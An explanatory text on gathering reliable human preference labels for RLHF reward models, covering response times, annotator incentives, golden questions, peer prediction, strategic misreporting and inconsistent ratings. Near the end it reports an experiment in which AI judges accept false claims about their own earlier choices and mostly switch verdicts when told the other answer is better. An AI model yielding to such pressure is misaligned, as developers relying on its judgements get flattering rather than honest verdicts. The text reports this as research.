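The time someone takes to choose costs almost nothing to record. Psychologists have found that people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model explains this by assuming that a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. Let Δ be the difference in value between the options. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at rate Δ, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at *a* or −*a*. A cautious person has a higher *a*. The model implies that

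*P*(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2*a*Δ))

average decision time = *a* × tanh(*a*Δ)/Δ.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the gap multiplied by 2*a*. When *a* is 1, the two formulas give the following results, with time in the model's own units.

| Difference in value | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
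| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference rises from 2 to 4, the picks barely change but the decision time halves. So response times are most useful where picks provide the least information, as in the gym where nearly everyone said yes to both the pool and the sauna. If we count a pick of one option as 1 and the other as −1, the average pick divided by the average decision time equals Δ/*a*. In the third row, 0.964 divided by 0.482 gives 2.

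Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this ratio to identify a person's favourite option as reliably as possible within a fixed total answering time. They give the example of a shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look identical, but a slow one suggests that the customer was tempted. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then used it to simulate further answers. In these simulations, using response times consistently reduced mistakes about the favourite option. Because the simulated answers came from the model, they don't test whether real people follow it.

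The ratio requires averages over repeated choices, which RLHF data rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, solve this by training one model to predict the average time *t* for each pair and another to make a rough estimate *g* of the gap in value. They then fit the final gap *r* by minimising the average of

(*y* − (*T* − *t*)*g* − *rt*)²,

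where *y* is the pick, coded as 1 or −1, and *T* is the time the person actually took. The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted time. If *t* and *g* are both 10% too high, the final gap is only about 1% too high. Without the middle term, it would be 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for simple linear rewards, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the method uses only picks, but much more slowly when it also uses times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds a related proof, also based on drift-diffusion, that a model can adapt to people with unfamiliar values if it sees their response times as well as their picks, which it cannot always do from picks alone. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times in their experiments, including those for a large dataset of real preferences between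 images.

In simulations, adding response times let Kaufmann and colleagues match ordinary training with only 61 to 83% as much data, but the real annotation times recorded in MultiPref did not help. They note that the crowdworkers also had to grade their preferences, rate several qualities and justify their answers, which lengthened the recorded times and may have hidden any relationship between response time and strength of preference. A cleaner test would record separately when each annotator picks an option. Li and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, so a slow response can reflect distraction rather than indecision.

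Long answers pose a more basic problem that a cleaner recording would not solve. The drift-diffusion model assumes that a slow decision means the options are close in value, but an annotator may also be slow because the important difference is hard to find. A spelling mistake in the first line takes a second to notice, while a wrong drug dose may take five minutes to check. A reward model that treated speed as strength of preference would then learn that spelling matters more than the dose. A developer could detect this by asking annotators which of the two errors they would rather correct, then checking whether they had responded faster to that error.

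## Getting careful and honest answers from annotators

Response times are evidence of an annotator's preferences only if she spent the time reading. Bids, grades and plain picks also depend on her having read the answers. She may skim them or click at random to save effort. She may also read both answers, form a view, and report a different one to change how the model behaves. Tests that check whether she read the answers will not detect this kind of lying.

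### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists study hidden effort with the principal–agent model, in which a principal offers a contract and an agent then decides how hard to work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to an AI company and an annotator. The annotator reads each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. She gets utility *G*(*w*) from her pay *w* and loses *E*(η) from the effort. She dislikes risk, so an extra dollar matters less to her the more she earns, and each extra bit of care takes at least as much effort as the last. The company gains μ(η) from the quality of her labels and pays *w*.

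The company cannot see η, so it cannot simply pay the annotator for the level it wants. It also cannot mark her labels right or wrong, because careful people disagree about many pairs. It cannot infer η from the finished model either, because it trains the model on her labels together with those of many other people.

The usual solution is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. Let *p* be the probability that a careful annotator picks the first answer in a pair, and *q* the probability that the expert does. They agree with probability

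½(1 + *c*η), where *c* is the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½).

If 70% of careful people would pick the first answer, and the expert picks it with the same probability, *c* is only 0.16. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who never reads. For pairs that split 95 to 5, *c* is 0.81 and the careful annotator agrees 90.5% of the time.

Most pairs in real datasets are close. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would have to pay experts to redo 10 to 50 percent of them.

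### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose showing an annotator some pairs twice and counting how often she gives the same answer. The probability of a match is

½(1 + (1 − δ)η),

where δ/2 is the chance that she changes her answer to a pair she reads carefully. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats herself 95% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time. It makes no difference whether other people share her taste.

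Fisher information, which measured how much the gym learned about its members from each answer, also applies here. One check provides *c*²/(1 − *c*²η²) units of information, with *c* replaced by 1 − δ for a repeated pair. When η is 0.8, a repeated pair provides 1.68 units and an expert's check of a 70:30 pair provides 0.026, so one repeat provides as much information as about 65 expert checks. An expert's check of a 95:5 pair provides 1.13 units, which removes most of the repeated pair's advantage.

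These figures hold only if attentive people rarely change their minds. In the survey about whole lives, respondents repeated 74% of their choices after four weeks. That would give an estimate of 0.52 for δ even if every respondent were attentive.

The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time a pair is repeated, without reading either answer. Swapping the order of the two answers the second time would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who goes by length.

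### Turning checks into pay

A company can pay a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a test, or pay a little more for each successful check. Under either scheme, a weak check makes pay depend heavily on luck. Suppose an annotator would want $2 more per batch to read 90% of the pairs carefully instead of 80%. With repeated pairs and a δ of 0.1, the extra care raises her expected score by 4.5 percentage points, so each point has to be worth at least 44 cents to her. With expert checks of 70:30 pairs, it raises her expected score by 0.8 points, so each point has to be worth at least $2.50. If the company checks 50 pairs, luck will typically move her pay by about $2 with repeated pairs and $17 with expert checks. An annotator who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept this variation.

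Liu and colleagues measure how far the company's payoff falls short of what it would earn if it could see effort directly. Let *n* be the number of checks and *I* the Fisher information of each. They prove that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*In* log *n*) under the best bonus scheme, and to 1/(*In*) when pay rises with each success, which is the fastest rate possible under any contract. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with a bonus, and to 25% with pay per success. These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't establish which scheme is better when a company has only 20.

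The researchers illustrated the results with calculations that used the four datasets and assumed utility functions. Repeated pairs generally did better than expert checks, and their advantage was largest where the pairs were closest. But no annotators worked under these contracts, so the calculations do not show how real annotators would respond.

### Golden questions

Companies can also mix in golden questions, which are pairs with a known answer. With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 15, an annotator who guesses passes 2% of the time, and one who is 90% accurate passes 99% of the time.

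Annotators who read some questions carefully fall in between. The table is for an annotator who is right 90% of the time when she reads carefully and 50% of the time otherwise. The last column gives her expected bonus minus the dollar value of her effort, if passing earns her $10 and reading every question carefully takes $10 worth of effort.

| Share of questions she reads carefully | Accuracy | Chance of passing | Bonus minus effort |
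|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Half | 70% | 42% | −$0.84 |
| Three quarters | 80% | 80% | $0.54 |
| All | 90% | 99% | −$0.11 |

Of these four options, she does best by reading three quarters of the questions carefully. Reading the rest carefully too would raise her chance of passing by only 18 percentage points. A $20 bonus would make it best for her to read every question carefully, but the company would pay out more than twice as much on average.

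*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about this kind of easing off. If annotators' effort were fixed above the pass mark, the variance of the test result would fall exponentially as the company added questions, so luck would quickly stop mattering. But a more reliable test also lets annotators work closer to the pass mark without much fear of failing. To keep effort at the level it wants, the company has to accept a variance that falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions.

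The paper also gives two rules for choosing golden questions. The questions must have clear answers, since a careful annotator who faced only 70:30 pairs would be right 70% of the time and would pass the test above 42% of the time. They must also look like the other questions, or annotators will read only the golden ones. The researchers recommend using a few tens to a hundred of them, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

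To find clear pairs cheaply, they used an existing reward model and kept the pairs it was most confident about. On most of the six datasets, the model matched the human label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Some golden questions came from this procedure, while others were ordinary attention checks with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who made a mistake, and the gap was larger when the reward model had chosen the golden questions.

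This is evidence that realistic golden questions are better at identifying careless annotators, but it doesn't show that they make anyone more careful. Also, if a reward model chooses these questions and is most confident when one answer is much longer, annotators can pass by picking the longer answer.

### Scoring annotators against each other

Peer prediction scores annotators without known correct answers, using how well each annotator's labels predict her peers' labels. A common version subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two careful annotators each pick the first answer half the time, they might agree on 73% of pairs, but one's label for a pair would match the other's label for a different pair only 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 23 percentage points. Someone who always picks the first answer matches her peer equally often in both comparisons,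 so she scores zero.

An annotator scores best by reading carefully if everyone else does too. But annotators can score higher by all following an easy rule that gives different answers to different questions. For example, if they all pick the longer response, and it comes first in half the pairs, they agree on every pair and score 50. Two annotators who copy the same chatbot and match on 95% of pairs score 45, nearly twice as much as the careful readers.

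Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to remove the reward for copying a chatbot's answers. The company has a chatbot label the pairs itself, then compares annotators only across pairs to which the chatbot gave the same answer, such as 100 pairs where it picked the first answer. Two annotators get a positive score if they match more often on the same pair than on different pairs. Two who copied the chatbot will have picked the first answer nearly every time, so they match about equally often in both cases and score close to zero. Two who read the answers will sometimes disagree with the chatbot, and will tend to do so on the same pairs, so their score is positive.

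Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 real comparisons by replacing some annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. A real annotator scored higher than a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% or less for four other methods. In the worst tenth of the mixtures of annotators, this figure was 77% or lower for the new method and 45% or lower for the others. The method works less well if the company and the cheats use different chatbots. It also offers little protection against someone who reads the answers and blends her own view with the chatbot's.

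#### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed another scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to an encouraging one and the typical prediction was 25%, everyone who picked the blunt answer gets log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Those who picked the encouraging answer get log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

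The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who likes the blunt answer will tend to expect more support for it than other people do, so she will also expect the group to underestimate that support. Her honest answer therefore has the highest expected score. The proof assumes that the group is large, that its members start with the same beliefs and interpret their own opinions in the same way, and that the others answer honestly. A developer using the method would have to collect many labels for each pair, each with a prediction.

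### Annotators who answer with AI

Chatbots weaken nearly all of these checks. An annotator who guesses rarely passes the 20 golden questions, but one who pastes each pair into a chatbot that is 90% accurate passes 99% of the time. A chatbot is also likely to give the same answer when it sees a pair twice. Strict testing can therefore lead annotators to copy a chatbot's answers instead of guessing.

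Most of the evidence about how often annotators use language models comes from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reran a summarisation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33 to 46% of workers had used a language model. In Prolific's *LLM use in research*, which deliberately used a task that made AI attractive, around 30% of participants used one, and simple countermeasures cut that by almost half. In a survey of around 800 Prolific users reported by Stanford GSB, a business school, nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work.

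*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers online, 44 had noticed participants using AI. The most common clues were a recognisable writing style and unusually fast completion. Annotators who only click on the better answer leave no writing to examine, but they also save less effort by using a chatbot, so rates for writing tasks may overstate the problem for preference labels.

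Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. OpenAI has thousands of such contractors, so these dismissals don't show how common the practice is.

Low agreement with other people is becoming a poor way to identify annotators who use AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models classified texts for social science studies. The models agreed with human coders about as closely as the coders agreed with each other, on both reliable and unreliable tasks. A group of 165 online workers agreed with the coders less. A company that drops annotators for low agreement might therefore lose people who do their own work and keep those who copy a chatbot. However, these were classification tasks with written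 rules, and people may differ more from models when judging which answer they prefer.

Copied labels can be accurate and still mislead a developer who believes that they record what people prefer.

### What a biased annotator can tell a developer

Now suppose an annotator reads everything but thinks chatbots should be slightly more cautious than the company does. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of situation in 1982. In game theory, cheap talk means any message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can verify. (Survey researchers borrowed the name for their warnings about hypothetical bias.)

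Suppose the right level of caution for some type of question is a number *m*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The annotator knows *m* and sends the company a message, and the company then chooses a level *y*. The company loses (*y* − *m*)², and the annotator loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)², where *b* is her bias, so she wants *y* to equal *m* + *b*. In this example, *b* is 0.05.

An annotator who wants the company to believe a number 0.05 higher than the truth cannot credibly report the exact number. If the company believed her, she would say 0.55 when the truth was 0.50. If the company subtracted 0.05 from every report, she would add 0.10. Only coarser messages, such as "low" or "high", can be credible, because exaggerating would then make the company's estimate too high even for her.

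When the company hears that *m* lies in some interval, its best choice is the midpoint. If *m* is exactly at the cut-off between two intervals, the annotator must be indifferent between the two messages, so her ideal level, *m* + *b*, must be halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval must therefore be 4*b*, or 0.2, longer than the one below it. Three intervals of lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the range from 0 to 1. Four would have a total length of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is too long. So there can be at most three messages, and with three the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467.

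| Message | What the company learns | Level it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | *m* is below 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | *m* is between 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | *m* is above 0.467 | 0.733 |

The company's typical error (the square root of its average loss) is 0.13, compared with 0.29 if it had no message from the annotator. If it let the annotator set the level, the error would be only 0.05. A small conflict of interest can therefore destroy much more information than its size suggests. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no message is informative.

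Real annotation differs from this model. Many annotators contribute, their biases may partly cancel, and few know how the company will use their labels. Most annotators may also have no wish to influence the AI being trained, in which case the company's problem is getting them to make an effort rather than getting them to be honest.

### How one labeller can gain by misreporting

A labeller who wants to steer the model can exploit the way RLHF combines people's preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers, described here as a choice between two styles of answer. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. A balanced style scores 0.5 on each, and a technical style scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The developer estimates each person's values from their comparisons and picks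 the style with the highest total.

| | Balanced style | Technical style |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ana's value if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after she misreports | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the developer picks the balanced style and Ana gets 0.5. If Ana labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, the developer picks the technical style, which gives her 0.75 and Ben nothing. She can do this without lying about which of the two styles she prefers, by choosing colder answers in other comparisons. The developer then thinks the balanced style is worse for her than it is.

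Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce the total benefit from nearly the best possible to nearly zero, no matter how many honest labellers there are.

#### What strategyproof methods give up

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total, even with unlimited data.

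The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that when three or more options can win, the only deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always picks the same voter's favourite. In RLHF, such a rule could choose one labeller's favourite model even if it is worthless to everyone else and another model would serve everyone, including her, almost as well as her favourite serves her.

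To get round this result, the researchers assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Suppose three labellers' weights for detail are 1, 2 and 6. If the third exaggerates to 600, the average rises from 3 to 201, but the median stays at 2.

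Estimation errors still leave a small incentive to misreport. The bound on what a labeller can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of policies that a misreport could bring about.

The guarantee also requires that the developer be able to adjust each feature independently of the others, and this matters a great deal in practice. The guarantee doesn't apply in the example with Ana and Ben, where getting more detail meant giving up warmth. Trade-offs like this are why labellers' interests conflict.

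The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and a third gives it +10, the average is +2.7 but the median is −1, so the model will avoid the feature even though it would raise the labellers' total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the highest possible total as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen in a large population whose opinions are skewed in this way.

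### Charging for influence and paying for accuracy

Other researchers use payments to make honesty worthwhile, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that their report imposes on everyone else. Suppose the values for Ana and Ben are in dollars. Without Ana, the developer would pick the balanced style, which is worth 50 cents to Ben. If Ana is honest, the developer picks that style anyway, so she pays nothing and gets the 50 cents it is worth to her. If she misreports to get the style worth 75 cents to her, Ben loses 50 cents, so she pays 50 cents and is left with 25. Honesty is now her best strategy, and the developer still picks the style with the highest total value.

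Unlike the median method, this mechanism accounts for how strongly people feel and works even when features conflict. But the developer needs to know values in dollars, and people with more money can afford more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so they designed a method without them.

Charging for influence makes people who already care how the model behaves take account of others. A bonus for accuracy is meant for people who may not care at all, and it gives them a financial reason to label accurately without giving them a stake in the outcome they are judging.

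If the cardiologist who compares answers about drug doses earns a bonus for passing golden questions, she has a reason to read closely. But her expected loss from picking the worse answer is only the bonus multiplied by how much a wrong label lowers her chance of passing, which is the same whether the golden question is about a fatal dose or a misplaced comma. If the official answer to a golden question is wrong, she is rewarded for repeating the error.

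## Checking whether labels record preferences at all

An annotator can read both answers closely, try to be honest and still have no preference between them. If the form has only two buttons, she will press one anyway, and her label will look the same as one from someone with a firm preference. Bonuses and golden questions can't reveal the difference, because they are designed to prevent or catch carelessness and dishonesty.

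### Why an honest label may mislead

The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in 1964. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered by coin flip. Answers given two years apart were no more alike than answers given four years apart, which suggests that people weren't gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and that most of the others answered at random. He estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electricity.

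Researchers call such random answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

In other cases people do form a preference, but only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case among chatbot ratings. A user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the chatbot declined to take a side. The same annotator scored that reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The two scores may reflect things the annotator cares about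 without recording a settled judgement.

Annotators may also have stable preferences but interpret the question differently. When asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and another for steps to follow. A developer who mistook this disagreement for a difference in values might build a separate model for each annotator when clearer instructions would have been enough.

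The remedy therefore depends on the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving questions that lead people to construct preferences, and rewriting criteria that people interpret differently.

### Four tests of consistency

A real preference should stay the same when irrelevant details change, so most tests collect the same judgement twice and change such a detail in between.

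#### Repeating an item

The simplest test is to ask the same people the same question again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten people compare the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They chose it again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it only "slightly better".

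Low agreement shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. If we ignore ties, two different groups of people could produce the 68% agreement. In one, 36% of the labels record a fixed view and the rest are coin flips. In the other, everyone has a mild preference and picks their favourite 80% of the time. A reward model can learn from mild preferences but not from coin flips. Asking a third time would not distinguish the groups, because people in both would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases.

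Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't answer from memory. On a $5,000 project, repeating 5% would cost an extra $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20, the standard error of an annotator's agreement rate is about ten percentage points, so 20 repeats are enough to identify most people who guess, but not to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 80%.

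#### Rewording an item

Researchers can also reword the question without changing its meaning. If "How harmful is this request?" and "How dangerous is this request?" produce very different ratings, the ratings depend on the question's wording as well as the request. Researchers can show the two versions to different annotators, which requires no extra labels, or show both to the same annotators several days apart, which shows which annotators are sensitive to the wording.

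The test is valid only to the extent that the two versions of the question mean the same thing. Asking whether an answer is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a criterion, so people with stable preferences could reasonably change their ratings.

#### Swapping positions

In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A developer can check whether position affects labels by showing annotators the same two answers again in the opposite order. Some annotators would change their minds even if the order stayed the same, so the developer should compare swapped repeats with ordinary ones. If annotators make the same choice in 68% of ordinary repeats and 60% of swapped ones, position probably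 accounts for the eight-point difference. Neither kind of repeat detects annotators who always pick the longer answer.

#### Comparing related items

Someone who values privacy should tend to favour it across different questions. If an annotator protects privacy in one comparison and ignores it in the next, she may not have a coherent view. But she may also have a good reason to treat the two cases differently, so this test provides the weakest evidence about any single label.

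None of the four tests detects annotators who consistently apply their own interpretation of "helpful". To find them, developers can interview annotators about how they made their decisions. Developers can also look for groups of annotators who rate most answers alike but differ on a few, which suggests that those answers mean different things to them.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. One was PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings whose participants Kirk and colleagues later invited back to bid for subscriptions. The other was from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

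The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In a wider pool of similar PRISM prompts, the rate was 55%.

These rates include differences that may be justified. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the responses were not identical, so one may have deserved a higher score. The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four the researchers thought one request was more harmful.

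The other three pairs of requests are a fairer test, because the researchers judged that they differed only in wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% of the time for two requests about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. The average rating also differed by 15 points between the two reactor requests, so the wording shifted judgements in a particular direction as well as making them noisier.

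#### The same reply, rated twice

PRISM also reports 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

| Researchers' explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
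| Confusion or inattention | 4 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 |

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how often people change their ratings. The explanations for the inconsistency are also the researchers' interpretations. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that anyone might have about them. But someone who judged each greeting against the other replies on the screen could reasonably give the same greeting different scores.

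#### Verdicts that change

The researchers claim that for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random set of that person's ratings varied. They treated high variation within a theme as inconsistency and did not use repeated or reworded items for this analysis.

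They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen requests are 11% of the total, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two results. Since removing the consistent half also changes verdicts, the difference of six requests gives a better idea of how much inconsistency matters. Verdicts also change easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. If 55% of people consider a request harmful, a random group of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time, even if all five are perfectly consistent.

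High variation within a theme can also be a sign of good judgement. Someone who rates a question about self-harm statistics 10 and a request for methods 90 will seem less consistent than someone who rates every mention of self-harm near 90. This may help explain why the apparently consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. They also found that age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance. Li and colleagues, who collected the ratings, interpret much of the disagreement among their participants as real differences in values. Both interpretations could be partly right, since each person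 rated each request only once.

### Choices swapped without people noticing

An experimenter can tell people that they chose something else, instead of asking them to choose again. When psychologists secretly swapped photographs of faces that people had just picked, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026) repeated this with chatbot responses in *Aligning to Illusions*.

Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset made by Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead.

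Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure probably overstates how many choices reflected no preference. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, people gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered their choice and not read the page carefully. In only 21% did the reasons clearly match the swapped response. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". The page also displayed just one response, which made a swap harder to spot.

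In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses, and the company records the choice before anyone explains it. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, so a company that asks annotators to justify their labels gets poor evidence of a prior preference. Wu also found that participants' original choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is stronger evidence that many preferences in this dataset are weak.

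#### Telling AI judges that they chose the other answer

Wu then tested whether AI judges would do better. Fifteen models, all released in 2024 or 2025, each compared 200 pairs and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told them that they had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

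Some of the models that noticed were relying on their own written explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed nearly every time.

Open disagreement had a larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. This is a problem for developers who discuss verdicts with an AI judge, but not for those who record only its first verdict.

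### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, then trained two reward models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then tested both models on comparisons with their original labels.

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the small model, and when 33% were wrong for the larger one. But the models' accuracy, the share of pairs in which they scored the chosen response higher, hardly changed. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B, and someone then reverses some of the labels at random.

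| Labels reversed | Share of labels for A | Fitted gap | Drop in accuracy, Wu's small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score, and A keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. But the gap between the scores starts shrinking with the first wrong labels, and in this example it halves when 22% are wrong. A developer who monitors only accuracy would see little sign of this.

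The developer could offset a uniform shrinkage by adjusting λ, but the errors also changed what the small model rewarded. Reversing 30% of the labels raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29, and the resulting model disagreed with one trained on the original labels about 20% of the time.

Wu tested whether this affects what users would read by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scoring the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the error rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Even the model trained at the 50% error rate gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to pick from.

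### Why errors on close pairs do more harm

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Most of the signal survived when the largest-gap pairs were reversed, but reversing the smallest-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. In that second case, the small model disagreed with the original one 40% of the time, about as often as if half the labels had been wrong at random.

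Random errors are less harmful because they are spread out. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 pairs one answer is plainly off topic, and the other 300 are subtle pairs, with a modest, accurate answer and a confident one containing a small mistake. If 300 errors fall at random, about 210 subtle pairs keep the right label, so the model can still learn to prefer accuracy. If all 300 errors fall on the subtle pairs, every label there favours the confident, mistaken answer. The 700 easy pairs cannot correct this, because they contain no information about confidence or small mistakes.

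The Bradley–Terry loss adds to the effect, because once the model has learned the easy pairs, most of the remaining training comes from the close ones. But the loss also gives the most weight to labels that contradict a confident prediction, so it doesn't explain why reversing the clearest labels did so little harm.

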